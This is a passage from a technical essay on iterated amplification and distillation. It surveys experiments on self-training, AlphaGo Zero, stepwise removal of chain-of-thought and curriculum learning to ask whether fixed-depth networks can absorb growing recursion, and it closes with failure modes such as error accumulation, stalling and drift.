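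This gives limited support to the argument that each round only has to absorb one level, because the answers always fit into the network. Christiano and colleagues also trained X directly on correct answers, without any splitting, and it learned all five puzzles somewhat faster. Suitable weights for a nine-layer network therefore existed in every case. With the method of joining jumps, nine layers are enough for up to 192 moves, and the puzzle needed at most 63. The experiment showed that X could learn from amplified answers almost as well as from correct ones, but it didn't test what happens when the answers no longer fit into the network.

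Even with correct answers, X had to start with small puzzles to learn the large ones in a reasonable time. Gradual training made it easier to find good weights, but it didn't give the network more layers.

### Sums that get longer by one digit

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, ran a similar loop on ByT5, a language model that reads text one character at a time. They used a version with 582 million parameters that could hardly add single digits before training. Their method, SECToR, teaches the model two ways to add:

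- In fast addition, the model gives the sum immediately.
- In slow addition, it adds the last two digits, notes the last digit of the result and restates what is left as a shorter problem. For 141 + 123, it notes a 4 and goes on to 14 + 12.

The researchers supplied correct examples for numbers of up to six digits. By then the model could do the slow step for seven-digit numbers almost perfectly, though its fast answers at that length were still poor. From there on, it trained only on data it had produced itself.

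Each new round added one digit. To solve a seven-digit sum, the model simplified it five times, gave a fast answer after each simplification, and used the most common of the five answers. A mistake in the first simplification could make all five answers wrong, while a mistake in the fourth could affect only the last two. The model then solved the same sum with the two numbers swapped, and SECToR discarded the example if the results differed. The model was trained to give the remaining answers immediately. It moved on to the next length once it passed a test by getting at least 75% of the fast sums and all of the slow steps right.

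This is amplification and distillation in all but name. The slow step splits the question, the fast answers come from the current model, and each round trains the model to skip the splitting. The loop worked for 22 rounds, from 7 digits to 28, and broke down at 29 because too many errors had accumulated. These are the final model's scores on 100 sums of each length, without any written steps:

| Digits | Right immediately |
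|---|---|
| 1–29 | 98–100% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 31 | 79% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 33 | 26% |
| 34 | 2% |
| 35 or more | 0% |

In this experiment, there were more levels of amplification than layers in the model. Simplifying a 28-digit sum to single digits takes 27 steps, and this version of ByT5 has 24 layers, 18 to read the problem and 6 to write the answer.

However, the serial work hardly grew. A column passes a carry along only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so looking three columns to the right determines the carry 999 times out of 1,000. A model that did this for every column, and guessed in the remaining cases, would get nearly 99% of random 29-digit sums right. We don't know that ByT5 used this rule, but it could have reached its score without deeper computation. A method of constant depth can compute even the rare long carries exactly.

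A lack of layers probably didn't stop the training either. In another run with the same 582-million-parameter model, the researchers gave correct examples only up to five digits, and self-training reached 21. The network was equally deep in both runs, so depth can't explain why one run ended seven digits earlier than the other. A smaller, 300-million-parameter model started from eight digits and reached 24. Zhang and Parkes suspect that a larger model or stricter checks would go further.

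Zhang and Parkes also found that accuracy on 30-digit sums had little to do with the number of carries or the longest run of carries. A run of carries isn't necessarily a chain, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model had no trouble with long chains. In 777 + 888, for example, every column produces a carry by itself. Zhang and Parkes didn't separately count the columns that add up to 9, which produce a carry only if they receive one.

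Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, got much further with a network of only six layers. The network started from correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each round, it answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and trained on its own answers. After 84 rounds, it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In a separate experiment, it went from copying strings of 10 digits to strings of over 120 in about 100 rounds.

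A network that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers too. Lee and colleagues relied on this instead of splitting the problem, so their experiments involved no amplification. They didn't have to filter the network's answers for addition and copying, but for multiplication and finding routes through mazes, accumulated errors made training fail until they discarded answers of suspicious length or used majority votes.

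The six-layer network did not need to do more serial work in each forward pass as it went through the 84 rounds, because it wrote its sums backwards, starting with the last digit. Each new digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before, which the network can work out from the digit it has just written. A 100-digit sum takes about 100 forward passes, and none of them has to do more serial work than a pass in a 16-digit sum. For multiplication, the network wrote out the intermediate results, and for mazes it listed every point along the route. The experiment shows that a small network can keep learning from its own answers over many rounds, but it doesn't show how many levels of amplification fit into one pass.

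### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, ran the loop on a far larger scale. Christiano described its parallel with amplification and distillation that same year in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that gives every move in a position a probability and estimates who will win. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. The more often the simulations choose a move, the more likely the program is to play it. Distillation trains the network's move probabilities to match how often the simulations chose each move.

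The larger of two training runs took 40 days and 29 million games. Its network had 79 layers, plus a few more to produce the outputs. DeepMind's system saved a new version every 1,000 training steps, about 3,100 in total. If a new version won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it began generating the training games.

Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which one entrant was the network alone, playing whichever move it considered most likely.

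| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. By the usual formula, the network alone, 2,130 points behind the full program, would win roughly one game in 200,000. Still, it was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten a champion using its own search on 176 graphics processors. So after many rounds, the network played almost as well with one forward pass as AlphaGo Fan did with a large search.

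The remaining gap shows that the network hadn't learned everything that search could find. Silver and colleagues ended every game after at most 722 moves, so if distillation were exact and each round added just one move of perfect lookahead, 722 rounds would lead to perfect play, which no search can improve. The long training run may have had up to 3,100 rounds (Silver and colleagues don't say how many new versions passed the 55% test), yet search still greatly improved the network's play at the end.

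Some gap would remain at every stage short of perfect play, even in a network with plenty of spare layers, because a better network also makes the search better. The gap therefore doesn't show that the network's layers were full. The tournament also exaggerates how much distillation lost. Players had five seconds per move, enough for around 20,000 simulations at the speed of the training games, but the network had learned to copy searches of only 1,600.

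Comparing networks of different depths trained on the same games would show whether depth was the limit. Silver and colleagues came close to this. They trained several networks on one fixed set of games, and replacing a 12-block network with one of 20 larger blocks (39 layers) improved the program by more than 600 points. But the deeper network also had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and make deep networks easier to train. The improvement could have come from the added depth, the connections or both.

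AlphaGo Zero's network learned both to copy the search and to predict who won each game. The winner provides an outside score, which iterated amplification lacks. The network could therefore learn that a kind of position usually wins, even 200 moves before the end of the game, without first going through 200 rounds that each looked one move further. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly noted that the end of the game keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. So success in Go is weaker evidence about adding levels one at a time than one might infer from the number of rounds.

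AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early. In a ladder, the attacker keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and the defender has only one way to escape each time, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. Whether the group survives depends mostly on what lies in their path. Working this out move by move takes dozens of sequential steps, but a network could also look along the diagonal. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's network passes information to neighbouring points, so 18 layers are enough to carry it from one edge of the board to the other, and even the smaller network had 39. AlphaGo Zero therefore probably learned ladders late because this shortcut was hard to find during training or rarely mattered in early games, not because the network had too few layers.

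There is a similar gap in chess. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a program that used only the move probabilities of a Leela Chess Zero network achieved fast-game ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess. That is far above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players, while Leela with search is among the strongest chess programs.

### Why so much search fits into a few layers

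Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, discussed this compression in a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. A ten-layer network, he said, can do only ten steps of thinking in a row, though many things can happen in parallel at each step. Yet such a network, with perhaps fewer than three million parameters, can approximate the result of an extremely deep search and will probably beat most human players without searching at all. (AlphaGo Zero's own networks were deeper.)

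Jang illustrated the loop with a curve of playing strength against the number of simulations. If 1,000 simulations raise the program from one level of play to a higher one, distillation lets the network start near that higher level, and another 1,000 simulations take it higher still. He said that over time the network alone can do the work that once needed a large cluster of processors, although search will always add some strength. He also said that a given round might not improve play. If the network's evaluations of the positions at the end of its search are wrong, the search can produce worse moves than the network would have chosen by itself.

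Jang explained the compression by saying that players mostly need to know something coarse about the future. It's often possible to predict who will win, because many different continuations lead to the same result. Nobody can predict exactly where the stones will be in 100 moves, since one different move now changes everything after it. He compared this to weather forecasting, where we want to know where the hurricane will go, not the wind speed at every point. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, contrasted this with hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that no such coarse pattern should be left, and Jang agreed.

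Jang's explanation gives good reason to expect a lot of compression where an answer depends on broad features, as it may for a transit design, but not where it depends on every step, as in tracing a program. He also said explicitly that the network approximates Go and doesn't solve it. His account covers what one network learned, and it doesn't imply that the same layers could also hold whatever another round of search might add.

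### Language models since 2025

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests applying AlphaGo Zero's training loop to language models. Developers would let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same final answers without that reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. According to the essay, this could take a model a very long way before it "runs out of steam". Several groups have since run similar loops, but most let the new model keep writing out its reasoning.

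The company Deep Cogito calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* describes models of up to 671 billion parameters that have absorbed part of their reasoning into their weights, and so write reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. At that rate, a model would use 400 tokens where R1 uses 1,000. It would still get 400 forward passes in a row, so it wouldn't have to compute its answer in a single pass.

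In another experiment, the reasoning chains got longer. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to improve on its own solutions to competition mathematics. The model's separate thinking mode was switched off, but its answers could run up to 32,000 tokens.

| Training step | Problems solved | Tokens per answer |
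|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

Accuracy tripled by step 30, while the answers became more than four times as long. After that, the answers kept getting longer, but accuracy didn't improve. Part of the earlier improvement may well come from better mathematics per token, but the figures can't separate this from the effect of longer answers. The model learned at least partly to take more serial steps instead of compressing them.

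In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, too, the model revises entire written solutions, so after a round of training teaches it to produce a later attempt first, it still writes out a whole solution. In the paper's theory, much also depends on which step developers train. If they trained only the revisions, for three rounds and with exact copying, the second attempt would become as good as the initial model's fifth, but the first attempt wouldn't change. In the experiments, the first attempt improved anyway, which the paper attributes partly to the weights that the two tasks share.

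*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tests whether a self-training loop gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. The problems come from a small language for transforming strings, in which it is easy to generate a problem together with its solution but hard to solve a given problem. An exact interpreter checks every answer. The model trained repeatedly on its own correct solutions, with no stronger model to learn from, and solved more problems within a limited number of attempts over successive rounds.

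The paper then gave the original model many more attempts at each problem. In every training run, the original model eventually overtook the trained one. So the loop had made good answers more likely, but it hadn't taught the model to solve problems that the original couldn't solve with enough attempts. If the same is true of other loops, rising scores over many rounds don't show that a network is doing deeper computations. But this loop amplified the model by having it try again, and H's splitting might produce answers that repeated attempts never would.

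No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined the three things needed to push the loop past a network's depth: a task with no known shallow method, enough levels to use up the network's layers, and answers without written steps. Zhang and Parkes used sums with more levels than their model had layers, but addition needs little depth. Lee and colleagues ran many more rounds than their network had layers, but let it write the answer digit by digit.

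Such an experiment wouldn't be expensive. The eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained directly could track about 110 operations from A5. One could start a similar network on lists of 8 operations and double the length each round, using a program that splits each list in half, runs the network on each half, and combines the two results. The fourth round would reach 128 operations, slightly more than direct training achieved.

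The result would be more informative if compared with the same network trained directly on correct answers at each length, and with a deeper network put through the same rounds. If the loop fails at 128 or 256 operations where direct training succeeds, the network had enough layers and the loop caused the failure. If the loop and direct training fail at about the same length but the deeper network succeeds at longer ones, depth is the likely limit. If the loop gets the eight-layer network well beyond 110 operations, gradual training can find methods that direct training misses, which would be the best evidence so far that small steps are enough.

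## Training a model to skip its reasoning steps gradually

A round of distillation can fail because no setting of the network's weights gives the right answers, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. In the 2018 experiments, for example, nine layers were enough for the full-size puzzles, but X learned them in a reasonable time only after starting with small ones.

Let F be the set of functions that a network can compute under some setting of its weights, and let fₙ be the target function of round n. The network can represent fₙ if fₙ is in F. It can learn fₙ if training, starting from the weights of round n − 1, reaches a setting that computes fₙ. Everything the network can learn is therefore in F, but it may be unable to learn much of F. Small steps give training a better starting point and easier data, but they don't enlarge F, which depends only on the network's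 design.

A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a burglar needs at most 40 tries, but the clicks don't help if no combination opens the lock.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from models that first learn to write out their reasoning and then learn to leave it out a few tokens at a time.

### Removing the steps from long multiplication

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this kind of training and called it stepwise internalization (CoT is short for chain of thought). The main model was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. It first learned to multiply with all the steps written out. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens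 from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained.

| Digits in each number | Tokens of written steps at the start | Right after direct training | Right after gradual removal | Right with steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

For nine-digit numbers, removing all the steps takes about 31 passes through the data. The finished model is 11 times as fast as one that writes its steps, and almost as accurate.

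*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method without gradual stages. It trained one model to write out the steps and another to predict the first model's internal states from the question alone. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit numbers, where gradual removal reached 95%.

Deng and colleagues point out that the model has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in a nine-digit multiplication. But most of those steps don't depend on one another, so the result supports the one-level argument less than it seems to. A network can multiply every pair of digits in parallel and then add up the results, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do this for numbers of any length. The model also writes its answer starting with the last digit and can read each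 digit back before it produces the next, so it gets up to 18 forward passes to write the answer to a nine-digit multiplication.

On seven-digit numbers, training failed when the researchers removed 16 reasoning tokens at a time instead of eight. It also failed without a safeguard that occasionally removed a few more tokens than scheduled to make the next stage less abrupt. Even with every safeguard, accuracy fell to zero at one point before recovering. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting conditions, but only one model learned the task. Because both runs used the same network, weights that could do the task existed for the failed run too.

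With 11-digit numbers, the model was still right more than 70% of the time when the researchers removed some of the steps, and it was four times as fast as with the full chain. When they removed all the steps, accuracy fell to zero. Arranging the written steps as a binary tree, with sums merged in pairs, didn't help.

Deng and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's limited capacity, but they also mention that another team trained GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps. That team mixed shorter and longer problems and used techniques specific to arithmetic. A network of this size can therefore do 11-digit multiplication, or at least a very similar version of the task, so the training method is the more likely cause of the failure.

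### Inside a two-layer network that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, separated the two kinds of failure with even smaller networks. They trained a two-layer network from scratch on four-digit multiplication. With gradual removal, it got every test problem right. With direct training, it got less than 1% right, and so did a network with 12 layers. Two layers are enough for this task, so the 12-layer network can't have failed for lack of depth. (The GPT-2 Small of Deng and colleagues reached 29% with direct training, but it had already learned from ordinary text and saw ten times as many examples.)

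The researchers then looked at how the successful network multiplies. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting with zero. Each digit of the product depends on a column total:

total(k) = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of the total is digit k of the product, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408.

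In the first layer, each attention head picks out a pair of digits, and the network stores information about their product at various positions in the text. In the second layer, other heads collect the products that the current column needs. The written steps followed a different order, going through the second number one digit at a time and keeping a running sum. So the network learned its own method, as Christiano and colleagues expected distilled models to do.

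The directly trained network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest. It never learned the other four. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but hardly ever a whole product. Bai and colleagues fixed this just by adding a small extra output to the second layer and training it to predict each column total. The two-layer network then reached 99% without seeing written steps. So gradual removal works, but a network can also learn a shallow method without it.

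*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the usual layout of the problem, in which the digits are in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a network with only 321 parameters can multiply by applying the same local rule repeatedly. This supports the view that multiplication is hard to learn mainly because of how developers present it. It isn't evidence about what a fixed stack of layers can compute in one pass, because the network repeats its rule.

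### Distilling a multi-step method all at once

In 2024, researchers at Meta tried to remove the intermediate steps all at once. They had the open model Llama-2-70B answer questions using various multi-step methods, kept mainly the answers that it reached consistently over repeated attempts, and trained the same model to give those answers directly. They called this System 2 distillation, after psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It amounts to a single round of amplification and distillation, with a fixed multi-step procedure in place of H.

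In two of the tasks, the multi-step method had the model rephrase the question before answering it:

| Task | Before training, without rephrasing | Before training, with rephrasing | After distillation, without rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

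When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement to 98% therefore came from training on filtered answers rather than from the rephrasing.

Another method resembles amplification more closely. To judge which of two answers is better, the model lists criteria, compares the answers on each criterion separately, and merges the verdicts. The distilled model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did. The criteria can be applied in parallel, so this tree, like the one about transit designs, needs little serial depth.

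The exception was chain of thought for mathematics, where the model did poorly after the researchers trained it on final answers to 7,461 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* therefore describes the method as a partial success.

This experiment is only weak evidence that a chain of calculations doesn't fit into one pass, because just 57% of the training answers were correct, the training set was small, and the model never saw an intermediate step during distillation. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 examples from the same family of problems and removed the steps gradually. With this method, Mistral 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as Llama-2-70B, scored 51%, compared with 38% after direct training and 68% with its steps written out.

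The remaining gap could be due to depth or to training. The number of layers doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, scored 31% after gradual removal, compared with 74% when it wrote out its steps. GPT-2 Small scored 30% with 12 layers, and Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, scored 51%.

### A curriculum for parity

Researchers have proved how much small steps help on some tasks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, studied a task called parity. The input is a list of n values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k positions count.

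With n = 30 and k = 16, there are 145,422,675 possible sets of positions. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the missing value reverses the answer half the time, so training can't narrow down the sets gradually. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, when k grows in proportion to n, gradient-based training of limited precision learns essentially nothing from a polynomial number of examples that include only final answers.

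Written steps make the task much easier. They multiply the 16 values in pairs, then multiply the eight results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each of the first eight results is the product of just two of the 30 values, and there are only 435 pairs to choose from. Once the network can predict these results, training blanks them out and moves up a level:

| Stage | Intermediate results blanked out | What the next layer learns to compute |
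|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 products of two input values |
| 2 | 8 | 4 products of those results |
| 3 | 12 | 2 products of those results |
| 4 | 14 | The answer |

The blank positions stay in the input as padding, where the network can store intermediate results. After stage 4, the network computes the answer from the 30 values in one forward pass. Huang and colleagues proved that log₂ k stages are enough in general, with slightly more than n² examples in each. When they trained a four-layer network on the case with 30 values, its error jumped at the start of each new stage but quickly fell back, and it ended with 100% accuracy.

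The theorem assumes a network with log₂ k layers, one for each stage. Huang and colleagues also decide in advance which layer works on which level, and they keep most other parts of the network fixed. Each stage trains a new layer, while the layers below keep what they have learned. With k = 32, the proof would require a fifth layer for the fifth stage.

A single layer can compute parity by counting, so in this case only the training method requires all these layers. Another method might need fewer.

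### Learning long chains from short ones

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that probably does need depth. Each question requires the network to alternate between facts in the prompt and facts it has already learned. In the paper's example, John plays quarterback, the football game is on Sunday, and the question is what day John plays. The first two facts are in the prompt, but the network has to know already that a quarterback plays football.

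In the general version, the prompt contains k rearrangements of N items, σ₁ to σₖ. The network's weights have to store k more, π₁ to πₖ, which it can only infer from examples. For a given item x, the answer is

f(x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

If every training example uses the full chain, the number of examples or the computation has to grow like N^(ck) for some constant c. The proof covers methods that use their data only through approximate averages, a standard model of gradient descent. If training also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k squares N^(ck) but multiplies k⁴N⁶ by 16.

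Wang and colleagues proved that training also works on chains of all lengths at once, instead of starting with the short ones, because a layer receives almost no useful signal until the layer below it has learned its part. This may also explain why X learned the puzzle about following a table from easy to hard although it got all five ranges of k at once. In a test, a more ordinary transformer learned chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained on length 4 alone.

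This is a good argument for iterated amplification as a training method. H's subquestions supply the easier cases, without which a network might never learn the hard ones, even with plenty of layers.

The theorem again assumes enough depth, here log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer learns the hidden rearrangements, and each further layer doubles the length of chain that the network can follow. Twelve layers are enough for k = 2,048, and thirteen for k = 4,096. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers believe that tasks of this kind need a number of layers proportional to log k, unless the network is much larger in other ways. This belief depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. If the belief is right, a network with a fixed number of layers and a practical width will fail on long enough chains, whatever the order of its training examples.

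Like the one-level argument, both proofs use induction from one stage to the next. They work because each new stage has an untrained layer available. To reach arbitrary recursion depth, a fixed-size network would have to learn each new level in layers that already hold earlier ones.

### Shortening the steps instead of deleting them

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to shorten reasoning rather than eliminate it. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) analyses a common approach, in which training gradually replaces each group of written steps with one hidden state that the model feeds back into its input. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains each hidden step separately instead of judging only the final answer, which makes training more stable. In *CIRF* (2026), the model writes a short sequence of special tokens that stand for pieces of reasoning, using longer sequences for more complicated problems.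 In *Sep-Latent* (2026), the model keeps taking hidden steps until it produces an end marker.

All of these models run through their layers several times before they answer. If training replaces 200 written tokens with ten hidden steps, the model still makes ten passes in a row, and each pass only has to do the work of about 20 tokens. Hidden steps that nobody can read also add to a model's opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it. So these methods let models reason with less compute, but they aren't evidence that one pass can do more reasoning than it could in 2024.

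### How removing steps compares with a round of distillation

A stage of step removal is much like a round of distillation. In both, a network of fixed size starts from its previous weights and learns to produce without help what it could already produce with help. Deng and colleagues compare each stage to context distillation, which trains a model to answer as if a certain text were still in its context. Step removal and iterated distillation also both start at the lowest level. The first reasoning steps removed depend only on the question, and the later ones build on them. When Deng and colleagues removed steps from the end of the chain instead, training went much worse.

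Step removal differs from iterated amplification mainly because it starts with the full chain. Before training began, a program had written out all 246 tokens for every nine-digit problem, without errors. In round 1 of iterated amplification, nobody has the answers for round 20, and mistakes can build up, as they did in the model that taught itself addition.

The final task also stays the same throughout step removal. If GPT-2 Small can represent nine-digit multiplication after the last stage, it could have done so before the first, and the stages only helped training find the weights. In iterated amplification, the target function changes every round, and the serial depth it requires may grow. Going from nine digits to 11 is more like a new round. The method of Deng and colleagues stopped working at 11 digits, though probably not because the model had too few layers.

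Distillation also leaves out the kind of information that made multiplication learnable, because X's training data doesn't include H's subquestions or the replies. In each round, developers could first train the model to write the subquestions and replies before its answer, then remove them a few tokens at a time. They could also use the replies as hints, as Bai and colleagues used the column totals. Either change might make a round easier to learn, if the network can represent that round's answers.

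But such a record covers only the newest level, because the current model answers H's subquestions without showing its steps. To record the lower levels too, developers would have to work through the whole tree for every training example, which distillation is meant to avoid.

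## What the model becomes when a round no longer fits

When a round's answers no longer all fit into the network, training still produces a model, but the model reproduces only some of the answers. H still asks it subquestions in the next round. The effect depends on which answers the model misses and how much H's later questions rely on them.

### Subtrees that get stuck

Paul Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed this problem in 2018, in the comments on one of Dai's LessWrong posts. Their first example was translation, which a network can learn from pairs of matching sentences. H would instead split the job into questions such as what a phrase could mean or whether it is an idiom, so the model would have to learn linguistics in order to translate. Dai noted that machine learning could already produce translators but, as far as he knew, not linguists.

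Christiano called this a general restriction on iterated amplification. Without it, he wrote, the whole problem would be mostly trivial, because the people inside HCH could do all the research needed to build a safe AI and then leave the decision to that AI. He later specified that the tree as a whole may take any amount of computation, which he expected to be exorbitant, but that learning all the subtasks can't be much harder than learning the task itself.

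Dai proposed a case that breaks this rule, in which a network has to predict some property of a molecule. The network might do this quite well from measurements of other molecules. But if H knows quantum mechanics, one of H's subtasks would be to simulate the molecule, which Dai thought much harder to learn than the property. If H doesn't know quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks would be to discover it, which seemed harder still.

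Suppose that predicting the property takes eight layers, simulating the molecule takes 40, and the network has 12. The network has enough layers to predict the property, but it may never get correct answers to train on, because H's answers depend on the simulation and the model that H consults can't learn to simulate. So a tree can fail at an intermediate step even when the network is large enough to learn the final answer.

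Christiano replied that making the prediction doesn't require simulating anything. He wrote that the full tree would solve the problem easily, but that with distillation steps in between, "many of those subtrees will get stuck" because the model can't learn to handle them. Amplification should instead find whatever structure lets an ordinary network make the prediction. Sometimes that structure would be a rule that works for no visible reason, and developers would then need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

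Dai asked why H should look for such rules by splitting questions, when developers could train separate models on the measurements, check them as carefully as they liked, and give them to H as tools in the next round. Christiano thought this might happen, though he expected more natural ways to combine the two approaches. Such a tool would let H make progress on the molecule question, but training it requires measurements, and iterated amplification is mainly of interest for tasks that have none.

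The method's inventor expected the distilled model to keep up with only those branches of the tree that a network can learn, and hoped they would be enough.

### How one mistake in a hundred spreads

Errors can build up long before a network is full. Suppose H makes a mistake on 1% of the questions that H splits, and an answer is right only if H makes no mistake and both subanswers are right. Suppose also that mistakes are independent, that the unaided answers at the bottom are always right, and that distillation copies perfectly. If a(n) is the accuracy after n levels, then

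a(0) = 1

a(n+1) = 0.99 × a(n)²

which gives

a(n) = 0.99^(2^n − 1)

The exponent is the number of questions H splits in the whole tree. If each question needs only one subanswer, H splits one question per level, so accuracy is 0.99^n.

| Levels | Two subanswers per question | One subanswer per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | 96% |
| 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 8% | 92% |

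If distillation also gets 1% of the answers wrong in each round, accuracy with two subanswers falls to 28% at six levels.

Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. The final answer is often right even when a subanswer is wrong. For example, a small error in a construction cost rarely changes which transit design is cheaper. Copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same questions. If two subanswers are always right or wrong together, needing both is no worse than needing one, and the right-hand column applies.

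Distillation can remove random slips. If H occasionally adds two costs wrongly, in no particular pattern, a network that learns how H usually adds them won't reproduce the slips. Training answers that are 97% right could then produce a model that is right almost every time, and the next round would start from that model. But the network can also learn systematic mistakes, where H or the model gets the same kind of question wrong every time.

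Voting is another way to remove random mistakes. Schulman describes John von Neumann's idea for building reliable computers from unreliable parts, in which each part takes the majority of three separate copies of every input. This works only if the part that takes the vote fails less than one time in six, and H fails one time in a hundred. If H asked each subquestion three times and the errors were independent, accuracy would stay near 98.9% at any depth. Each training answer would take six model calls instead of two, but the extra calls wouldn't multiply from round to round.

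Christiano proposed a version of this in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. A commenter objected that it makes answers less reliable on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. The copies also have to differ from one another. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data from different random starting points varied widely on problems slightly harder than their training problems, so a vote across several networks gave more reliable answers than a single network. Voting helps when a network trained poorly by chance, but there may be no correct majority if every network of that depth has too few layers for the question.

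The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. The error rate may not stay at 1%, because later rounds require the same layers to do more. H may also select for errors unintentionally. Suppose H asks the model to rate 100 designs and picks the one with the highest rating. If the model badly overrates a design 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is badly overrated, and H will probably pick it.

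### Stalling

A model stalls when further rounds don't change its answers. Suppose a model can follow a table for at most 63 moves. To answer a question about 100 moves, H asks the model for the first 50 and then the next 50, and gets the right answer. The model alone gets it wrong, and another round of training doesn't change that. For 200 moves, H relies on two of the model's answers about 100 moves, so the amplified system is usually wrong too.

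Comparing the model with its amplified version would therefore show a lasting gap on questions one level beyond what the model can do. A model can also stop changing because splitting questions no longer improves the answers. In that case there is no gap and no reason for further rounds.

Recent training loops do level off. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) repeated a distillation method four times on a small open model, Llama 3.2-3B. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics started at 55.5% and was 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after the four rounds. Each round added about the same amount of computation, because it required new attempts from the model and new training.

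The string-transformation experiment in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* had less uniform results. On its easier problems, the first round raised the share solved within eight attempts by 6.4 percentage points and the second by 2.3. On the harder ones, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. Neither paper tested a deeper network on the same rounds, so the data or the training method could explain the slowdowns as well as a lack of layers could.

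### Drifting

A model drifts when it learns a confident approximation and later rounds build on it. Suppose working out how a delay spreads through a timetable takes more serial steps than the network can perform. On most days a delay stays on one line, so the model learns that it always does. H asks about the delays on each line, adds up the replies, and concludes that a design full of tight connections is reliable. The network can easily learn this conclusion, because adding up the replies takes few serial steps. In the next round, H uses the conclusion to compare whole designs.

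If developers now compare the model with its amplified version on users' questions, the two agree, as they would after a successful round, but both are wrong.

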